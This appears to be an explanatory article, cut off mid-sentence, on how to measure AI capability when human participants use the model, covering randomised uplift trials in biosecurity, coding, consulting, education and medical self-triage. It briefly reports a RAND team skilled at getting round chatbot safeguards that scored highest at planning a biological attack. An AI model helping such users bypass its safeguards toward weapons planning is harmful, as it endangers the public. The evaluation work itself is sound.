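# Measurement problems when a capability evaluation includes human participants

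## What changes when people take part in a capability test?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or what it can enable someone to do. Most capability evaluations need no human participants. The evaluator gives a language model a fixed set of questions, known as a benchmark, and a program checks the answers against a key. In other evaluations, people use the model to do a task, and the evaluator measures how well they do. Researchers call this a human uplift study. They run one when a decision depends on what people could achieve with the model, such as whether it makes programmers faster or enables someone without training to do dangerous biology.

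*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more recent Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result depends on the participants and the time limit as well as the models. Specialists in this kind of optimisation might have gained less, and a two-hour limit might have produced a different ratio. An evaluator can rerun a benchmark overnight, as often as the computing budget allows, but METR can't simply repeat this test on the same people, because they now know the task.

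Assisted performance is how well people do a task when they may use the model, and model-alone performance is how well the model does the same task without a person. Uplift is assisted performance minus, or divided by, the performance of a comparison group of comparable people who don't have the model. METR's comparison group also had a model, so the 1.8 measures the gain of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6, not over unaided work.

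The word "uplift" suggests improvement, but the measured effect can be zero or negative. Organisations also use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions, with no human performance involved.

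### Yardstick, judge, or part of the system

People appear in AI evaluations in three roles. They can be the standard of comparison, when the model works alone and the evaluator compares its output with what a person would produce. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. People can also be judges who grade the output. Finally, they can work with the model as part of the system under test, which is the only case where uplift exists, and the score then reflects what the two produce together.

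One study can use people in several of these roles. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 business consultants on data science tasks outside their skills. Some consultants received ChatGPT and training in its use, and a comparison group did not. Professional data scientists provided a benchmark. The consultants with ChatGPT beat the comparison group on three tasks but did not match the data scientists. If the researchers had compared these consultants only with the data scientists, they would have reported a shortfall and missed the uplift.

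### Random assignment and potential outcomes

Suppose a student would score 6 out of 10 on a task with a model and 5 without it. The model's effect on that student is one point, but no experiment can observe it. An experiment can measure only one of the two scores, because a student who repeated the task under the other condition would benefit from the first attempt. Statisticians call the two scores potential outcomes and write the individual effect as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the score with the model and Y(0) is the score without it.

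A randomised controlled trial estimates the model's average effect across participants rather than its effect on each individual. The researchers randomly assign who gets the model, regardless of skill, motivation or experience with chatbots. The two groups are therefore alike on average, and the comparison group's mean score can stand in for what the other group would have scored without the model. The difference between the two means estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). In a small trial, chance can still put most of the strong participants in one group. The average also doesn't show how the gains are distributed, which is important in a study of misuse. A mean gain of one point could come from everyone gaining one point, or from one person in five gaining five points and the rest gaining nothing.

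The reasoning also requires that everyone in the model group receive the same model throughout, and that one participant's result not depend on what another received. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* and describe how AI makes both requirements harder to meet, because developers update models during a study and people in the comparison group can easily get AI tools.

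Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 software developers working on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether AI was allowed. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers had little effect on the comparison.

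### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a study supports the claim someone draws from it. Social scientists have traditionally divided it into four kinds, and a study can do well on one and badly on another.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what the test is meant to measure, called the construct. After their trial, Wiles and colleagues had the consultants answer technical questions without ChatGPT, and found no evidence that those who had used it in the trial answered any better. The task scores are therefore a reasonable measure of what consultants can do with ChatGPT, but not of their own data science skill.

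Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the difference between the groups. *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of an undergraduate statistics course, sorted 50 students by hand into three groups: no language model during practice, free use of one, or guided use. It balanced the groups on first-week scores, but they could still have differed in diligence or earlier experience with chatbots, and either difference could look like an effect of the model.

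External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. METR's first developer trial found that AI slowed developers down by about 20%. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that this probably lowers their estimate of the speed-up, since the developers who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to decline. Even perfect randomization among the remaining volunteers would not correct this bias.

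Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the data support the conclusion, given the number of participants, the noise in the scores and the statistical tests used. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 people in four groups of about 25, which OpenAI says could detect only very large effects. If a trial of this size finds no statistically significant difference (one large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it), a moderate effect may still exist.

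### How to express the effect

Even a sound trial can leave different impressions, depending on how its authors express the result. Take a task that people either complete or fail, and two imaginary trials:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4.00 | 4.26 |
| 40% | 46% | 6 points | 1.15 | 1.28 |

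The difference is the success rate with the model minus the rate without it, and the risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second. The odds ratio divides the odds, which are successes per failure. In the top row, these are 8 to 92 with the model and 2 to 98 without it. The model adds 60 successes per thousand attempts in both trials, but someone could accurately report a fourfold increase in the top-row trial and a 15% increase in the other.

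Risk ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. Failures fall from 98% to 92% in the top row, a relative drop of 6%, and from 60% to 54% in the bottom row, a relative drop of 10%, so the bottom row now shows the bigger change. The odds ratio avoids this reversal, because counting failures simply inverts it, but few readers have a feel for odds. A risk ratio found in one group also may not apply to another. A ratio of 4 cannot apply to people who already succeed 40% of the time, since it would imply a success rate of 160%. And when success is rare, a single participant can change the ratio substantially. With 50 people in each group, one more success in the comparison group would raise its rate from 2% to 4%, which would cut the risk ratio from 4 to 2 but the difference only from 6 points to 4. Readers can work out all of these measures from both success rates and the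 group sizes, but not from the ratio alone.

For scores on a scale, researchers usually report the difference between the group means. For time, they often report a ratio, as METR did.

### From biological planning to other fields

The method entered AI safety largely through two January 2024 studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Their results are out of date because they tested models from 2023, but later studies have adopted much of their design and face many of the same difficulties.

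In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had 12 teams of three researchers play the attackers. Each team worked on one of four scenarios for up to seven weeks, with at most 80 hours per member. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two language models. Eight experts scored the written plans from 1 to 9, four of them for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. A plan's overall score was the square root of the product of its two scores, so a low score on either one lowered the result more than it would in an ordinary average. One team with 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations scored 2.37 overall, where an ordinary average would have given 2.88.

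Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52. If the models had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap of 0.22 points or more about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help plan such an attack, but twelve teams are weak evidence for that. Scores among the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread six times the estimated effect, although differences between the scenarios account for some of it. Mouton and colleagues thought that a team's make-up probably mattered much more than its access to a model.

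An extra team of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards achieved the highest score, 5.24. The authors attributed this mainly to the team's diligent reading of the scientific literature. But the team started late, and only four experts scored its plan. They also skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, so part of the team's lead may come from easier marking.

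OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students, all working individually. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five written research tasks in a session of up to five hours, and the human graders did not know who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. However, the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which refused some of them. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version. Participants with GPT-4 also gave more complete answers, but OpenAI noted that language models write at length while people do not always record everything they find, which raises doubt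 about the construct validity of the completeness measure.

None of these gains was statistically significant, but that finding depends on a disputed statistical correction. OpenAI compared many outcomes, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of comparisons. They acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if they had tested total accuracy alone. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction for this reason. Their objection has merit because the correction guards against false alarms, while OpenAI acknowledged that in a test for dangerous capabilities, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false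 alarm. OpenAI's own phrase, "mild uplift", describes the data better than "no effect".

Walsh also pointed out that both studies measured planning or information gathering, and neither showed whether anyone could carry out the work. Their results also didn't settle the matter for later models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey argued from examples that newer models could already guide motivated users.

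Researchers have since run human uplift studies in software engineering, cybersecurity and medicine. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used the method to measure 500 participants' productivity on work tasks. In education, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers that could test cause and effect in November 2026, up from 20 in March. Biosecurity researchers began to move from testing written answers to testing practical work. In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory joined OpenAI to prepare tests of laboratory tasks, and in 2025 a much larger trial had novices do laboratory work.

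## Is the score a property of the model, the person or the pair?

The score in a human uplift study depends on at least six things, so one can write it as a function:

Score = f(model, person, training, interface, time, task)

Here f stands for the average over many attempts, since the same person could do somewhat better or worse on another day. Without the person, f gives model-alone performance. Training then drops out, "interface" means the software that passes the task to the model, and "time" means the model's computing budget. With both the person and the model in place, f gives assisted performance. Uplift is the difference between two values of f:

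Uplift = f(model, person, training, interface, time, task) − f(no model, person, training, interface, time, task)

In an invented example, a comparison group scores 40 out of 100 on a task. Similar people who have the model but no training in using it score 45, those with two days' training score 70, and the model alone scores 90.

| Quantity | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Model-alone performance | 90 | How well does the model do the task with no person in between? |
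| Assisted performance, untrained users | 45 | How well do people do if they get the model today? |
| Assisted performance, trained users | 70 | How well do people do after two days' training with it? |
| Uplift, untrained users | 5 | How much does the model add for people new to it? |
| Uplift, trained users | 30 | How much does the model add for people trained to use it? |

The same model yields an uplift of 5 for participants without the training and 30 for those with it, so the phrase "the model's uplift" is incomplete without specifying the users and the conditions. A trial's average also depends on the mix of participants. The average uplift in a correctly run trial would be 10 if a fifth of the participants had the training, and 25 if four fifths had it.

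The model adds 30 points only if the training taught people how to use it and nothing about the task itself. If the training would have raised their unaided score from 40 to 50, the model adds only 20 points and the training accounts for the other 10.

The gain from the model depends on the training instead of being the same number of points for everyone. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means there is no single correct way to divide the 70 points between model and user. The effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed is still well defined, so METR could compare two Anthropic models without deciding how much of the result to credit to the participants.

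### Three views of what has the capability

One could credit the capability behind these scores to the model, to the pair, or to the model relative to a kind of user.

On the model view, the capability is already in the model, and users draw out more or less of it. In a note that METR published about a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, one of the people who ran the trial wrote that such studies measure a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it. Many participants may be slow to learn, and other companies may need months to build tools that make the model more useful. A score of 45 today can therefore become 70 next year without any change to the model. On a written task, a user could even score 90 by giving the model the whole task and submitting its output unchanged.

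But nobody can observe a maximum. The 90 comes from one prompt, one set of tools and one computing budget, and a different choice might give 95. People can also supply something the model lacks. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the study of business consultants by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, used tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong if the consultants simply let it answer. In the coding task, nobody in the comparison group achieved a perfect score, but five people with ChatGPT did. Calling that a capability of the model would credit it with work that the consultants did.

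This result is also the best argument for the pair view, on which the capability belongs to the person and the model together. *CentaurEval* (2025), a benchmark that compares people, models and human-AI teams on coding problems, provides some evidence on how the two combine. Of its 15 best participants, 12 reported relying on the AI for high-level strategy, and experts who studied the logs found that high performers reasoned with the model to find better approaches. Strong programmers may be more likely to use AI this way, so these findings don't show that using it this way caused the high scores.

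An objection to the pair view is that most pairs in a study exist for only a few hours. Nobody releases, buys or regulates a particular participant paired with a chatbot, and the pair's score matters only for what it implies about other people. In some pairs, the model also produces the whole answer, because the participant just pastes in the question and copies out the response.

The relative view treats the capability as something a model has for a kind of user, much as whether a shelf is within reach depends on both the shelf and the person. A model might enable trained technicians to do a task in a day but not help beginners at all. The advantage of this view is that an evaluator can test its claims by sampling the kind of user named. The consultants' results fit this view. Those who already coded competently gained 16 points from ChatGPT on the statistics task, compared with 20 for the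 whole sample, and 27 points on the prediction task, compared with 17. However, the consultants rated their own coding experience, and chance may explain part of these differences.

But it is hard to say how narrowly to define a kind of participant. "Novices" could become "novices with a biology degree", then "novices with a biology degree who use chatbots daily", and each step makes the claim more accurate but limits it to fewer people. The people in each group also change over time. Office workers in 2026 have had more practice with AI than office workers in 2024, so a result can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

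The relative view still suits most uplift studies best, because it requires evaluators to state and defend their choice of users. The model view suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, because users will keep learning after release. The pair view suits lasting pairings, such as a radiologist and the software they will use for years.

### Does a tool become part of the thinker?

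The pair view has a counterpart in the philosophy of mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Players rotate the shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. A 90-degree rotation takes about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 in the mind. Clark and Chalmers argued that everyone would readily call the on-screen process part of thinking if it took place in the head, so its location should not matter. They describe the player and the computer as a coupled system, in which both parts jointly govern behaviour, and argue that removing the external part would lower the system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would.

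Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the same address in the notebook he always carries. They hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook plays the role for him that memory plays for Inga. Their case depends on Otto consulting the notebook constantly, having easy access to its contents and trusting them automatically. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

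Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which Clark and Chalmers cite, applies a related idea to groups. Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship, where several people use instruments and charts to work out the ship's position together. In his account, called distributed cognition, the team and its equipment form a single system that computes the position, and the system's abilities may differ from those of any member.

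A chatbot in a trial meets few of the conditions that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. Participants have it for hours or weeks rather than years, and they have not endorsed its answers in advance. Automatic trust, another of the conditions, is awkward here because most evaluators would call a participant who trusted every answer careless. The looser idea of a coupled system fits better, because participants and chatbots respond to each other.

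Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, argue that being coupled to a cognitive system doesn't make something part of it. They open with a joke that, on Clark's theory, the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy and point out that nerve cells connect to muscles and make them contract without being part of the muscles. They argue that a process is cognitive because of its own nature. It must involve content that, unlike written words, doesn't get its meaning from social convention, and they think the evidence suggests that such processes occur only in brains. They also note that brains can process language while DVD players and digital cameras cannot. Language models weaken that contrast, but this doesn't settle whether processes outside brains can involve the kind of content they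 require.

Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron doesn't think either. He claims that the right kind of coupling makes a notebook part of a system that thinks, not that it makes the notebook itself a thinker.

This dispute has a limited effect on measurement. Uplift is a causal quantity, and both sides accept that tools affect what people achieve. The invented scores of 40, 45, 70 and 90 would be the same whichever side was right, and so would the reasons for random assignment. The dispute can change the construct, which is what the scores are taken to measure. Someone persuaded by Clark and Chalmers may see assisted performance as the person's real ability and a test without the model as incomplete. Someone persuaded by Adams and Aizawa would say that the test without the model measures ability, and that assisted performance measures what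 the person can get done. An employer or a biosecurity official mostly needs to know what people can get done, and whether they could still do it if they lost access to the model.

### Taking the model away

Researchers can study the effect of losing access by withdrawing the model and testing people again. If people learned from the model, they should score higher than a comparison group that never had it. If they only relied on its abilities, they should score about the same. They could also score lower, for instance because the model did work that would have given them practice.

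Wiles and colleagues included such a test in their trial at Boston Consulting Group in the spring of 2024. They assigned 986 consultants to two groups; 573 consultants began the experiment and 487 finished both of their tasks. One group received GPT-4 and 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The comparison group received training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Because the first group received both GPT-4 and training, and the other group was trained in web search, the trial cannot show the effect of access to GPT-4 alone. Each consultant was assigned two of three 90-minute tasks, and 44 data scientists who worked without AI set the benchmark.

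| Task | Comparison group, points below data scientists | ChatGPT group, points below data scientists | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

This advantage disappeared when consultants answered the technical questions without ChatGPT, even when a question related to a task they had just done. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which supports the body only while someone wears it. But the evidence that people learned nothing is weaker than the evidence for the uplift. There were only five questions, and many consultants probably already knew the answer to one of them, the probability of three heads in three coin tosses. The trial could easily have missed a modest gain in knowledge, and it provides little evidence about people who use a model for months.

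*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people can do worse after using AI than if they had never had it. The researchers ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first part. In the fraction trials, the model had already been given each problem and its solution, so that participants could just type "answer?". The researchers then removed the model without warning, and both groups did the same three final problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalised for wrong answers.

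| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by asking the AI. In total, the researchers excluded 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the comparison group, which left the comparison group stronger on average. In the second trial, they based exclusions on a test taken before the AI became available, and exclusion rates were similar in the two groups. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar that later disappeared, so both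 groups experienced a change of interface. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

Results also differed with how people used the AI. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. This does not show that asking for hints protects people's skills, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the comparison group, although neither group had AI help. More capable or more motivated people probably chose to work alone, and a similar difference could separate those who asked for hints from those who asked for answers.

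Both studies show what people can do just after losing access to the model. Neither can settle which of the three views is right, because all three predict that scores fall without the model. The results matter more for decisions about access. People who can do a task only with the model's help lose that ability when they lose access, whereas people who have learned from the model keep some of what they gained. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, so they could not show whether the losses last or whether they grow with daily use.

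### The case for evaluating teams

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They expect these evaluations to steer developers towards models that help people rather than replace them. The evaluations can also measure qualities such as helpfulness directly, and can be harder and more realistic than existing benchmarks.

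A summary of the project, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses the team's performance as Y = fᵢ(K, L), where i is the model, K is its computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Evaluators would report results for the person alone, the model alone and the team, and calculate the team's gain over each. In the invented example, trained users score 30 points higher with the model than alone, but the team scores 20 points lower than the model alone. The function also gives the value of one more minute of human time or a little more computing, which could help an employer decide what to pay for. The lab asks evaluators to specify who takes part and what training they may have, but the function's weakness is that L counts an hour from a trained user the same as an hour from an untrained one.

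Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that improving a model's accuracy when it works alone can make the team perform worse, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave. They also write that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse. This is true when people supply something the model lacks, such as the ability to do physical work in a laboratory, but not in the invented example, where the model scores 90 alone and the teams score 45 and 70. In that case, an evaluator who tested only teams would underestimate what the model can do.

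Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping tests of the model alone for quick screening, using simulated users for design work, and using real participants for systems close to deployment. This partly answers the most obvious objection, that human studies need ethics approval, recruitment and coordination, and would slow down research that now moves quickly. Shared platforms and crowdsourced participants could reduce this burden further.

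Another objection is that people vary in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can use larger samples, standard procedures and designs that test the same person under several conditions. But they acknowledge that participants' skill at working with AI is a particularly important confounder (a difference that could be mistaken for an effect of the model), and that researchers need to learn to measure it early on. Unless researchers measure this skill or randomly assign participants from a common pool, a team leaderboard could rank a model first because its users were more skilled.

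Kulveit and colleagues argue that the validated measures of trust or mental effort from human-computer interaction research would not work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries, because these measures rely on surveys, trained observers or people thinking aloud.

Simulated users would avoid much of the cost and noise. In *CentaurBench*, an assistant model writes advice for a weaker "worker" model, which then does the task. The benchmark covers seven kinds of real-world work and also has the assistant do each task itself, so it can distinguish skill at a task from skill at helping with it. Researchers can repeat the test as often as they like, but the worker is a model instead of a person. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness, emotions and diversity, and should not replace real participants.

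A proposed first real test would give software developers problems from public code repositories under four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, both working together in real time, and both working at different times. Participants would also solve problems without AI before and after the session. The study could estimate the model's performance alone, the uplift from each way of working with it, and any change in participants' unaided skill, all on the same kind of task.

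The claim that team benchmarks would lead developers to build more helpful models is plausible, but it is a prediction about incentives. Even if it is wrong, team scores contain information that model-alone scores do not. How useful that information is depends on the task. If an employer can hand the whole job to a model that scores 90, a team that scores 70 is of little interest. Team scores matter most where a person must stay involved because the work is physical, someone has to take responsibility, or the model cannot finish alone.

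### First use and practised use

An uplift study may aim to show how well people do with a model now, or how well they will do once they have practised. In the invented example, these scores are 45 and 70. If a report doesn't state the participants' experience, readers have to guess which one it gives.

A few hours with a model do not necessarily make people better at judging it. Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to answer particular questions correctly. After the tasks, the group that had used ChatGPT was 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the comparison group that GPT-4 would correctly answer each of the four questions it could not. The ChatGPT group did score highly on the tasks, but they had not learned where the model fails, which is an important part of AI literacy.

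Practice with the model can also change people's unaided score. Suppose that after a year of use, people still score 70 with the model, but their unaided score has fallen from 40 to 35. Comparing the same people with and without the model now gives an uplift of 35. Comparing them with similar people who never used it, and who still score 40, gives an uplift of 30. The extra five points come from lost skill rather than a more useful model.

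Nobody has a year of practice with a new model, and its developer may replace it before anyone does. An evaluator interested in practised use can train participants before the test, or follow their scores over a series of different tasks and estimate how quickly they improve. Experience with earlier models may give some indication if the new one works similarly.

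## Why do people using a model often score below the model alone?

In the invented example, the model scored 90 alone, but trained users scored only 70 with it and untrained users 45. Real trials have found similar gaps, and one of the largest comes from a study of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they had certain symptoms and decide what to do. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models from that year.

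### The Oxford medical trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios set in everyday life, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. They got credit for the conditions if at least one was on the doctors' list.

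The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a comparison group and collected 600 answers from each group. People in the comparison group could use any source they would normally turn to at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

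| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition appears in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant with the model chooses the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

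On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in about a third. The comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that people using the models had (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Its success rate was 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, so the uplift on this measure was negative by at least 12 points. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. About 43% of these choices were right overall, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

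The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap in identifying conditions. A list earned full credit if any condition on it was correct, so a longer list had a better chance, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when they answered alone, part of their lead comes from list length. The gap was much smaller for choosing an action, where only one answer was allowed: the models alone scored 56% and participants 43%. However, the models were also less accurate at that task, which left less room for a gap.

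The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real and frightening headache might describe it more carefully than they did, or might panic and describe it worse.

### Where the right answers got lost

The model can only work with what the user tells it. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

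Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to the emergency room. The second answer was right, because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the second participant wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the main signs that separate such a bleed from a migraine. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The researchers present the case as an example of inconsistent answers, but the first participant had left out the most useful detail, and GPT-4o gave its advice without a follow-up question about it.

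The models therefore mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% of their answers to the full scenario. They also mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In another, it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

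The largest loss came when users decided which suggestions to keep. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations but in no more than 34.5% of final answers, so users dropped about half of the good suggestions. The share they dropped may be higher, since some participants may have thought of a relevant condition themselves. Of the conditions participants named, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. Some relied on weak cues, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

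The models' output also contributes to this last loss. When two thirds of the entries on a list are wrong and all are presented in the same fluent style, someone without medical training has little basis for telling which are right. For example, conversations with Command R+ contained a relevant condition most often, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The differences between the three models are small enough to be chance, however.

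The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do when using them. The researchers tested the models on questions about the same medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For some scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Results from simulated users did not predict those of real users either.

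The first loss of accuracy occurs when users choose which facts to give the model. Exam questions don't measure this loss because someone has already selected the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such a prepared case and what a patient says the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by interviewing the patient. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, by Hampton and colleagues, the doctors' diagnosis after the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A score of 95% on prepared cases doesn't show that a model can get the relevant facts from a patient.

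### Do newer models change the result?

Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they did not know whether users would benefit or the gap would widen. Much of the later evidence comes from tests without users. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin repeatedly entered the same cases into several models. According to Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints*, newer models failed every attempt on fewer cases, but their recommendations varied more. For 42% of the cases, GPT-5 was sometimes right and sometimes wrong given identical input. A patient usually asks once and sees only one of these answers.

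In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked laypeople to decide how urgently a case needed care, before and after using a tool. Accuracy was 54.8% before using a language model and 54.2% after. With a good symptom-checker app, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Such apps typically ask the user a series of questions, so the user doesn't have to know which symptoms matter. That may explain the improvement, but the app and the language model differed in other ways too.

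Neither study repeats the Oxford trial with a current model, so neither can show whether the gap has narrowed. A model that prompts users for missing details could prevent much of the first loss. It would do less to prevent the last loss unless it also gave fewer and better suggestions.

### Novices and biology questions

In the Oxford trial, people with a model did worse than both the model alone and the comparison group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found that people with a model scored below the model alone on many tasks, but access to a model still greatly improved their scores. The study tested novices (people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments) on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

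Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds worked on six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. Another 47 people, with backgrounds in science or engineering and experience in Python, did the longer coding tasks. Each of them typically did one task, either with models or without. Participants working without models could still search the internet. Those working with models could use several together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

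Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this number is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate. They did better than the comparison group on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, they scored 53% and the comparison group 58%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that task, which removed much of the searching that a model could have helped with.

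Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which expert scores were available. They scored 41% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31% for experts, and 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22%. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, experts scored higher, with 33% to the novices' 25%. The experts had no language models and much less time per question, so these results do not show that the novices had reached expert level.

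The models often did better still when they worked alone:

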